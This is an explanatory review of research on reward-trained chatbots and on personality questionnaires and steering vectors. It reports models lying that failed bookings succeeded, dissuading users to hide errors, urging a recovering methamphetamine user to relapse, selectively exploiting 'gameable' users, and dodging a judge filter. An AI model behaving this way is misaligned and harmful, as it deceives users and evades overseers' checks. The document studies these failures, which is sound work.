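In the booking setting, the user asked for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always failed, and honest reports of the error tended to get low ratings. Besides falsely claiming success, the model learned to question whether the user should make the trip, or to keep asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

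In the advice setting, users were unsure about doing something risky for the first time, such as smoking. The simulator estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the chatbot's answer. If the user went ahead, they had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot could therefore get higher ratings by changing what the user did, and it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

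In the politics setting, liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users asked about public issues and rewarded agreement. The model was already fairly sycophantic before training. Afterward, it inferred each user's politics from the question and agreed even with extreme views.

The starting model behaved almost entirely well, apart from this early sycophancy and some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the team, because their method explores only by random sampling and the highest-scoring answers often went against the model's safety training. They think KTO is good at picking up small differences between acceptable answers, and that repeated rounds amplify these differences.

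### When only 2% of users are gameable

The first experiments assumed that every user was gameable. That assumption is reasonable for a failed booking, since nobody can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people value hearing unwelcome truths. Williams and colleagues therefore gave the model notes on each therapy user, describing the gameable ones as dependent on the chatbot and easily persuaded, and the others as independent. Only the gameable users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour.

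Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving high ratings, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while behaving properly with the rest. In one test, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days said he was tempted to use it to get through his shifts. The model told him to take a small amount when notes about him described him as dependent on the chatbot, but urged him not to when the same message came with notes describing him as open to other ways of handling stress.

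The model treated gameable users almost equally badly whatever their share of the population. In a post about the paper, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of such examples matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris from a small part of its training data. The selection method may also have increased these users' influence. With 2% gameable users, about three of 160 conversations would involve one. If the ten highest-scoring conversations of all 160 became the positive examples and these three were among them, 2% of the users would supply 30% of the positive examples. Something similar could happen in a live product if people who crave approval click thumbs-up more often than others.

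One might suspect that the word "gullible" and its synonyms gave the game away, so the team tried other cues with a population that was half gameable:

- When the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the first group faster than before. A description of someone as gullible may have made it more careful at first.
- When there were no notes and the opening messages gave little away, the model had trouble telling the groups apart from one message but not from two.
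- When the two groups sent identical opening messages, it could identify users only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The last result would probably change if gameable users were rarer. With equal gains and losses, a lie has a net expected benefit only when p exceeds one half. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue would have to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to raise p above one half. A habit of phrasing is unlikely to be that informative, but months of stored conversations might be.

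The experiments also treat gameability as a fixed trait, but *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) finds that people's susceptibility varies with context and that appeals to authority and emotion have the strongest effects. Someone who is usually independent may be gameable after a bad day. Even if few people are generally gameable, a larger share of conversations could therefore involve someone who is gameable at the time. However, a passing mood should be harder for a model to recognise than a permanent note in its memory.

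Williams and colleagues also had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They had to use a very insistent prompt to get detailed explanations, and such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, a developer looking for openly hostile intentions in this model's reasoning would rarely have found any.

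### Safety data and judge models

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by also training on good behaviour. They mixed two public datasets of safe and unsafe answers into each round of KTO, in some runs as up to 75% of the training data. Harm fell a little in some settings, but the model still learned most of the bad behaviour. A likely reason is that the model learns from the safety data how to answer ordinary harmful requests, and can at the same time learn from the ratings how to treat a particular kind of user.

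The team's more promising idea was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

Filtering the training data with a judge failed in the therapy and politics settings. The judge recognised most of the harmful answers, yet the model learned to write them anyway. Suppose an answer that mildly encourages harmful behaviour scores 6, neutral advice scores 5, and the judge lets both through. Training moves the model towards encouragement, and the next round's answers are more encouraging still. By the end, the judge was rejecting nearly every therapy conversation, so the model had become more harmful than the examples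 that trained it. A clean dataset isn't enough if the ratings within it consistently favour the slightly worse answer. A judge this accurate could still block harmful answers after training, before users see them.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm. The team had told it that users couldn't see the tool's output and that hiding an error counted as deception. The judge stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, a lie users would have discovered when they turned up, but the model switched to talking users out of booking. It told one user who wanted film festival tickets that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because as long as the ratings reward manipulation, removing one form of it makes room for another that may be harder to notice.

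### Why standard tests showed little change

Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. One sycophancy test measures whether the model's accuracy changes when quiz questions include a remark such as "I think the answer is..." Another measures whether the model's comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics become kinder when the user claims to have written it. The toxicity test scores the model's sentence completions for offensive language.

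Scores rose slightly for the politics model and the therapy model whose users were all gameable, but didn't change for the booking model or the therapy model with 2% gameable users. The advice model scored as less sycophantic than before, although it had become more manipulative. Adding safety data to therapy training improved the scores a lot without removing the harm, so a developer relying on these tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

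The bad behaviour spread beyond the situations in which the models had learned it. The model trained on advice, for example, also lied consistently about bookings. The tests probably missed the problem because their prompts didn't contain the cues that set it off. When a reader commenting on their post asked what would happen if the test prompts described a gameable user, Williams and colleagues guessed that the scores would get much worse. But a developer who doesn't know which cue the model has learned to use can't be sure of including it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead tests for manipulation directly, with participants in three countries.

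### How much can simulated users show?

The most serious objection to these experiments is that all the ratings came from simulated users. Williams and colleagues reply that these users needn't be typical. If 2% of users are enough to produce the effect, the result matters as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful answers in the same way. They find this plausible because people like to have their views confirmed, often rate an answer before its consequences are known, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Hostile users can also corrupt feedback data on purpose, a risk that *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines.

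This answers the complaint that most people aren't like the simulated users, but a simulator can also respond in ways that no person would. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that learned to exploit a simulated user's predictable phrasing, which raised their training scores without making them better at the task. Its remedy is to test the trained agent with a simulator built on a different model. In three of Williams and colleagues' settings, the chatbot and the simulated user began as the same model, which could make the user's preferences unusually easy to learn. The advice setting used a different model as the user and still produced manipulation, so the shared starting model can't be the whole explanation.

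The team thought an experiment on real users would be too expensive and, for subjects like addiction, possibly unethical. They instead cite a study in which training led a model to mislead human evaluators, and reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm. The best-known cases were on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. This suggests a connection but doesn't establish that training on feedback caused the chatbots' behavior.

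The settings are also contrived, as the team admits, because in real life booking tools usually work and risky choices often turn out badly. The team aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not how common it would be. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but a company deciding whether to train on ratings needs to know the frequency. If a tool fails once in a hundred bookings, lying improves the rating in only 1% of conversations. Among millions of users, that may still give the model plenty of examples to learn from, but the 99% of bookings that succeed would not reward lying.

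The researchers repeated the training on three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, to answer the objection that an 8-billion-parameter model is small. Harmful behaviour rose significantly in all three. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, though their training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show any added harm.

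### Larger models were safer in one setting and worse in two

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found that the effect of model size on exploitation depends on the setting. They adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings so that half the users in each were gameable, and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how much more it exploited gameable users than others. This gap tended to shrink with model size in therapy (rank correlation −0.84) but grow in advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72).

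Therapy and advice are similar tasks, so the team changed the advice setting step by step to find out why their results differed. Telling the model it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The results came close to those for therapy only after the team also added notes describing vulnerable users and stopped gameable users from writing in a more approval-seeking style. The larger models seem to have been better at both heeding an explicit warning and exploiting a hint in a user's tone.

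The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones, so the model mainly learns from answers it already writes fairly often. Williams and colleagues' version of KTO picks the best conversations from 160 prompts, so even a rare harmful answer can enter the training data if it scores well. This difference may explain why safety training protected some of the larger models in one study but not in the other. It is also a reason to doubt Williams and colleagues' view that the choice of method makes little difference. Live ratings are arguably closer to the KTO version, since users rate the few answers that stand out.

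Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection to safety training rather than model size. Two 7-billion-parameter models that had only been pretrained exploited gameable therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did. But those models lacked all later training, including training to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

A developer would struggle to predict which models will end up exploiting users. Three of the Qwen models showed no exploitation of therapy users at the start, yet the one with 4 billion parameters ended up worse than the two smaller ones. Most existing safety tests didn't predict the outcome either. A sycophancy test predicted exploitation for advice (a correlation of −0.87, with safer models exploiting less) but not for therapy.

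Exploitation wasn't the only way to score well, since answers that asked the user questions also got higher rewards in both the advice and therapy settings. The scores came from a simulated user, and when the team checked them against another language model, the two often disagreed. Three human annotators broadly confirmed the separate measurements of harm. Both studies used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is still unknown whether more safety training or more skill at reading people would have the stronger effect in those larger models.

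### Competing for a simulated audience

The same incentive applies when a model is trained to win over customers or voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two versions of each message. The model being trained learned from the version that the majority preferred. A variant called text feedback also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Each message was supposed to stick to the facts in a real product description, candidate biography or news article.

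The results for text feedback were as follows. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

| Model and task | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
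| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou present the increases as percentages of the starting rate, which makes them look larger. Qwen's false social media posts rose by 189%, which is substantial even in absolute terms. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, but that is only about three more in every thousand. The paper's summary sets this 14% beside a 6.3% gain in sales, although the two figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, misleading pitches rose by 5.7%, which is within the variation between repeated measurements.

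Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so gaining popularity doesn't always require deception. The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer.

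Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product pitches to the original model's 56% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The improvement in persuasion therefore carried over to people, but participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise such inventions because they can draw on outside knowledge, but many buyers wouldn't find out until the case arrived.

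## The case for short personality questionnaires

A yes/no questionnaire avoids the main problem with user ratings because no user gives the rating, so training doesn't reward the model for charming users. It also takes very little compute. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) ran up to 1,000 questions, each with two answers, through a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in about five minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, a developer could score 100,000 question-answer pairs in a little over four hours.

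Yes/no answers can be scored directly from the probabilities the model gives to Yes and No, so no judge has to interpret them. A free-form reply needs a person or another model to grade it, and graders make mistakes. Panickssery and colleagues, who used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a grader, note that its scores can depend on how the grading instructions are worded. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that a judge may mistake gibberish from a damaged model for the behaviour under test, for example by scoring nonsense as hallucination.

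The questions also stay the same, so a developer can compare scores across checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training. Users' ratings are harder to compare because users have different conversations with each new version. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six pretrained models and to versions of them later trained to follow instructions. The later versions scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness, and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism.

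### Items written by a model

Much of this research takes its items from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, also the source of the Anthropic statements that Im and Li used. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), by Tan, Chanin and colleagues, reports that a language model wrote 1,000 examples for each of more than 100 categories. The dataset's persona section has 133,000 statements across 133 dimensions, including personality, politics, religion, ethics and unsafe behaviour. These statements can cover topics that no human inventory does, such as whether a model would cooperate with other AI systems against human interests.

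Each persona statement comes with a confidence between 0.5 and 1, a preference model's estimate of how likely the label is to be right. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* kept only statements with a confidence of at least 0.85, and only dimensions with at least 300 such statements in each direction. Statements are easy to write, but only 70 of the 133 dimensions had enough clear ones by this standard. This matters more for training than for measurement, because a few wrong labels only blur an average score, while each one used in training pushes the model in the wrong direction.

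The confidence figure also concerns only whether a statement fits the trait. It doesn't indicate whether a model that answers Yes will behave accordingly.

### Human inventories

The strongest defence of questionnaires comes from research using tests that psychologists wrote for people. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two established tests of the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. One test has 300 statements and the other 44. The models rated each statement on a five-point scale instead of answering yes or no, but the scoring again used the probabilities of the possible answers. The peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

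Psychologists assess a test by looking at how scores vary across many people, but a model is a single respondent, so the researchers simulated a population. Each prompt gave the model a short biography and told it to answer as that person, such as someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. Combining fifty biographies, five wordings of the instruction and five ways of presenting the options gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The model saw each statement on its own, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones as they can with people.

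Serapio-García and colleagues first tested reliability, the degree to which the items for a trait agree with one another. One of their measures was Cronbach's alpha, which for k items is

α = k/(k − 1) · (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha is close to 1 if respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, and close to 0 if the items are unrelated. Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, had reliability scores in the mid to high 0.90s. PaLM 62B, which is the same size but didn't have that training, had alphas from −0.55 to 0.67. A high alpha is less impressive on a long test, though, because with 60 items per trait, an average correlation of only 0.2 between items gives an alpha of about 0.94.

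The researchers then tested construct validity by checking whether the two tests agreed about the same trait (convergent validity) and agreed much less about different traits (discriminant validity). They required same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait correlations by at least 0.40.

| Model | Correlation between the tests, same trait | Gap to correlations between different traits |
|---|---|---|
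| Llama 2 70B, pretrained only | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The third requirement, criterion validity, is that scores relate to other qualities as they do in people. For example, agreeable respondents should score low on aggression, and open respondents should score high on creativity. The larger instruction-trained models mostly met this requirement. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement.

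These tests are demanding by the standards of the field, and the best models did well. But even for GPT-4o, a same-trait correlation of 0.90 and a gap of 0.48 imply an average correlation of about 0.42, ignoring sign, between different traits. A developer who trains a model to raise its score on one trait may well change its scores on the others.

The 1,250 respondents are also characters that the model was told to play. The results show that a good model plays a described person consistently from one questionnaire to the next. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that this ability depends on the same mechanisms as understanding language and following instructions. The results are weaker evidence about the assistant that users talk to when it hasn't been given a biography.

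### Changing the scores with a prompt

The same team then tried to shape the traits using 104 adjectives, most of them from earlier research on how people describe personality, such as "silent" and "talkative" for the two ends of extraversion. Adding qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" let them request nine levels of each trait. In 11 of 12 models, the test scores followed the requested level closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. But going from the lowest level to the highest raised the median score, on a five-point scale, by an average of 3.67 points in Flan-PaLM 540B and only 0.78 in the small Mistral 7B Instruct. Small models were also poor at combining traits. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness rose by 1.75 points when the prompt set that trait alone, but by only 0.64 when it set all five.

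Scores from different questionnaires might match only because the questionnaires share a flaw, so the researchers also had four models write social media posts under the same prompts. They then rated the posts with software that estimates personality from text. These ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

This is good evidence that a questionnaire can detect a difference that also appears in a model's writing. It is weaker evidence for using the questionnaire as a training target, because the prompt caused both changes. A model told to be extremely anxious will agree with statements about worrying and also write posts full of words like "nervous" and "stressed". Training on the questionnaire changes the answers directly, and the experiment didn't test whether the posts would change too.

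Prompts affect some traits and behaviours more than others. In the dialogues studied in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), asking for a trait clearly affected openness and neuroticism but had less effect on conscientiousness and agreeableness. This may be because chatbots are already trained to be agreeable and conscientious, which leaves little room for an increase. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found that a prompt for an agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but hardly affected sycophancy.

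*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, is favourable towards the tests but notes that prompts can easily steer a model's personality, unlike a person's. This helps a developer who wants a cheerful salesman in one app and a calm tutor in another, but a score obtained under one prompt may not hold under another.

### Measuring a score and training on it

Most of this work measures scores without optimising them. Even the shaping prompts came from a list of adjectives rather than a search for the highest-scoring prompt. But Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that developers could bring a model's values closer to human ones by tuning for the corresponding traits, though they want the measures validated first. Serapio-García says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that there is no point in setting rules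 for AI if "you don't know what you're measuring or enforcing".

Researchers have trained open models on questionnaire items in experiments. Im and Li applied DPO to yes/no statements, and Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions with answers labelled A and B. Several members of the second group worked at Anthropic, but neither paper reports that a company trained a released chatbot this way.

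A small calculation shows how little the training has to change. Suppose the wanted answer to an item is Yes and the developer wants to raise P(Yes) from 0.30 to 0.95, counting only Yes and No. The log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), go from −0.85 to 2.94. So the gap between the model's raw scores for the two tokens has to grow by about 3.8, at the single position where the answer begins. The KL divergence for that prompt is

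0.95 · ln(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.70) ≈ 0.96

If a Yes earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the expected reward rises by 0.65 and the KL penalty is only 0.10, so this usual safeguard is too weak to stop the model from learning to answer Yes.

A free-form reply may run to hundreds of tokens without requiring the model to choose between Yes and No. If training affects only the positions where the model must make that choice, its questionnaire score can go from poor to excellent while every other reply stays the same word for word.

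Balanced items rule out the crudest version of this. If the model added 3.8 to the log-odds of Yes on every item, the probability of the desired answer would rise from 0.30 to 0.95 on items that call for Yes but fall from 0.70 to 0.05 on items that call for No, leaving the average at 0.50. To raise the average, the model has to tell the two kinds of statement apart, as Im and Li's did, but it needn't act on the difference anywhere else.

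### What fine-tuning on items did

Panickssery and colleagues tested how far such training generalises. For each of seven behaviours, they trained Llama 2 7B Chat once to show the behaviour and once to avoid it, each time with a single pass through a few hundred to 1,000 A/B questions. They then measured the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour on 50 new questions, and had GPT-4 rate free-form answers for the behaviour from 0 to 10.

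| Behaviour | Items: before | Items: trained towards | Items: trained away | Free text: before | Free text: trained towards | Free text: trained away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 3.66 | 0.20 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 2.82 | 6.49 | 1.60 |
| Hallucination | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 3.28 | 5.12 | 3.96 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.65 | 3.50 | 0.92 |
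| Accepting shutdown | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 4.75 | 8.86 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Refusal | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.34 |

(The paper calls the fifth behaviour "survival instinct", but its grading instructions give high marks for accepting shutdown.)

In six of the seven cases, training towards the behaviour raised both the item score and the free-text rating. The free-text rating for corrigibility more than doubled, while the rating for refusal rose only a little. So the model learned more than which letter to write, and the training run took about ten minutes on two graphics processors. This is the best evidence here for using short items as a target.

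Training in the other direction was less reliable. For refusal, the item score fell from 0.74 to almost zero, a far larger shift than in the worked example, but the free-text rating barely changed. Training against hallucination cut the item score by more than half, but GPT-4's rating of hallucination in the free-text answers rose slightly. For shutdown, the item score stayed the same while the free-text rating dropped to zero, so a developer who checked only the questionnaire would have missed a large change.

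After training on the sycophancy items, the model chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of new questions, so it had not learned the questionnaire. Panickssery and colleagues present sycophancy as a case where training on the items failed to carry over to free text, but this result can't show whether the training would carry over if a model did learn the items.

Each figure is based on 50 questions, and the results table gives no margins of error, so a change such as 4.62 to 4.34 could be noise. The larger differences are less likely to be noise. They suggest that training on questionnaire items often changes free-form answers too, but that the item score poorly predicts how much.

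Developers can also train on text that expresses a trait. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) describes P-Tailor, which uses separate sets of add-on weights for individual traits. *Personality Vector* (2025) alters personality by merging models, then checks the result with a questionnaire and by counting trait-related language in 300-word self-introductions. Writing a self-introduction involves more than picking an option, but it is still a model's description of itself.

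### Steering vectors from paired answers

Contrastive Activation Addition, the main subject of Panickssery and colleagues' paper, uses the same A/B questions without changing any weights. As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers run each question through the model twice, once followed by the letter of the wanted answer and once by the other letter, and record the activations at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference:

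v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the wanted and unwanted answers and N is the number of questions. If the wanted answer is A as often as B, the difference between the letters themselves averages out, and what remains should reflect the behaviour. To steer the model, the researchers add α · v to one layer's activations at every token after the user's prompt. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it.

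With Llama 2 7B Chat, raising α from −1 to 1 increased the item score for corrigibility from 0.20 to 0.91 and the free-text rating from 2.30 to 4.70. For preferring immediate rewards, the free-text rating rose from 0.20 to 4.38. In tests on a larger Llama 2, general knowledge scores changed little. Panickssery and colleagues write that the vectors carried over to free text in every case, but in their own figures for refusal, the item score rose from 0.42 to 0.89 while the free-text rating only went from 4.60 to 4.62.

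*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) supports the more favourable view. On most of its datasets, vectors built from average differences worked best in both multiple-choice and free-form tests, and the paper concludes that its findings carry over between the two. This shows that methods rank similarly in both kinds of test, but even the best method could have only a small effect on free text.

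Tan and colleagues tested the vectors on 40 datasets, mostly model-written, using Llama 2 7B Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured how much the gap between the scores of the wanted and unwanted answers changed as α increased. For some behaviours, the vector moved the gap in the wrong direction on nearly half of the questions. An average doesn't show this, because the result is the same whether the gap rises by 3 on half of the questions and falls by 1 on the other half, or rises by 1 on all of them.

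Part of the variation came from the answer format. The models were often easier to steer towards Yes than towards No, even though the data contained equal numbers of each. Balancing a questionnaire therefore doesn't remove this bias, which affects how far the score can move. Some datasets also had a bias towards A or B.

The vectors usually still worked when Tan and colleagues added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, but less well on average. They carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for developers, who mostly need steering where the model doesn't yet behave as they want.

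Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, asked how strongly a developer can steer a model before it loses other abilities. He tested seven behaviours in four models. For each behaviour and direction, he chose the steering strength that had the largest effect on A/B items while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit. He then tested that setting on new questions. The effects on the new items correlated closely with those on the items used for selection (rank correlation 0.945). However, only 37.5% of the settings passed both the behaviour test and the benchmark test on new data when the limit was one percentage point, compared with 72.7% when it was three. Even settings that passed could harm abilities outside the three benchmarks, and the effects carried over unevenly to free-form text.

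Researchers have criticized the reliance on multiple-choice tests for some time. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) objected that these tests leave out free-form writing, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still describes the effect of steering on such writing as understudied. Researchers still use multiple-choice tests partly because a one-letter answer gives them an obvious place to read the activations. *Sweep Less, Steer More* explains that with a long reply, they have to choose between the point before the reply starts, its last token and an average over the whole reply.

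Some newer methods use the model's written replies instead. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) instructs a model to act out a persona, such as an evil one, collects 100 replies and has a judge model score how far steering changes what the model writes. *PERSONA* (2026) applies vectors to the Big Five and has three judge models score the replies. In all three judges' scores, stronger steering brought out more of the trait, up to a ceiling for traits that the model's training already favoured. These methods measure something closer to what users see, but they need judges, which removes some of the efficiency that made short items attractive.

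## Do ratings track what is good for the user?

The manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments involved simulated users, but OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o reached real users, at a time when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI explained what went wrong in two posts. It published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* within days of the update and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025.

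### The GPT-4o update

The update included the reward for thumbs-up and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, and that user feedback probably amplified the resulting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect. Neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs signal likely contributed but has not been established as the cause.

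Besides complimenting users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

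The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model. The restoration took about 24 hours.

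The A/B test was a poor check on this model because it measured the same kind of signal that training had rewarded. Yet user feedback also helped expose the problem within two days of the full launch. OpenAI doesn't specify whether thumbs-up ratings fell or people complained in words. If the feedback was mostly complaints, many users did recognise the flattery, and the rating buttons recorded their opinions poorly.

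In its first post, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would help only if users eventually recognize flattery and stop being pleased by it.

### Ratings of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined this question using data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm that a government agency is stalking the user, decide for him whether his partner is a bad person, or draft a message that he sends to an ex-partner unchanged. The researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next. They counted harm as actual only if the conversation contained signs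 of it, such as regret or a step the user had taken because of a false belief.

Serious cases were rare. Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though still above one in 10,000. Signs of actual harm involving beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actual harm involving actions appeared in 0.018%. Personal subjects carried much more risk than technical ones. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

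To study ratings, the team drew a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions, and was consistent across subjects.

In conversations where harm had visibly occurred, ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, but were well below average when users had made a value judgment or taken an action that wasn't their own. Users who had sent messages that Claude drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most users with a false belief still held it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. These users typically asked Claude for confirmation, received it, and built a larger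 theory on it.

Part of this divergence follows from the method, because the researchers treated regret as one sign of harm, and someone who regrets a conversation will naturally rate it badly. But developers who train on ratings have the same problem, since a thumbs-down can only record harm that the user has noticed by the time they click.

The higher ratings for risky conversations also have an innocent explanation. Someone who asks for a ready-made apology to a friend and gets a good one has handed over a personal task, but has good reason to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer. They also can't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and because each rating applies to a whole conversation, a thumbs-up may be for something other than the risky part. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and over 95%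 of its classifications fell within one severity level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

The team then tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, scored answers the way users did. They selected 360 artificial prompts that were especially likely to draw a harmful answer, such as a direct verdict on a question of values that users should settle for themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the team picked the one the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these answers. The share of harmful answers among those picked changed little as the sets grew.

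On these prompts, the reward model neither caused the problem nor prevented it. If a developer combined it with a reward for thumbs-up, it would do little to counteract users' preference for such answers. The prompts were unusual, though, and the grader sometimes labelled two answers differently when the researchers could see no difference between them.

### Advice about quarrels

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't show how an agreeable answer affects the person who reads it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this effect directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026).

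They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about a late document or forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

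The human figure for the forum posts is 0% only because of how the team selected the posts. The human answers to the general requests came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). These answers may be blunter than what most people hear from a friend.

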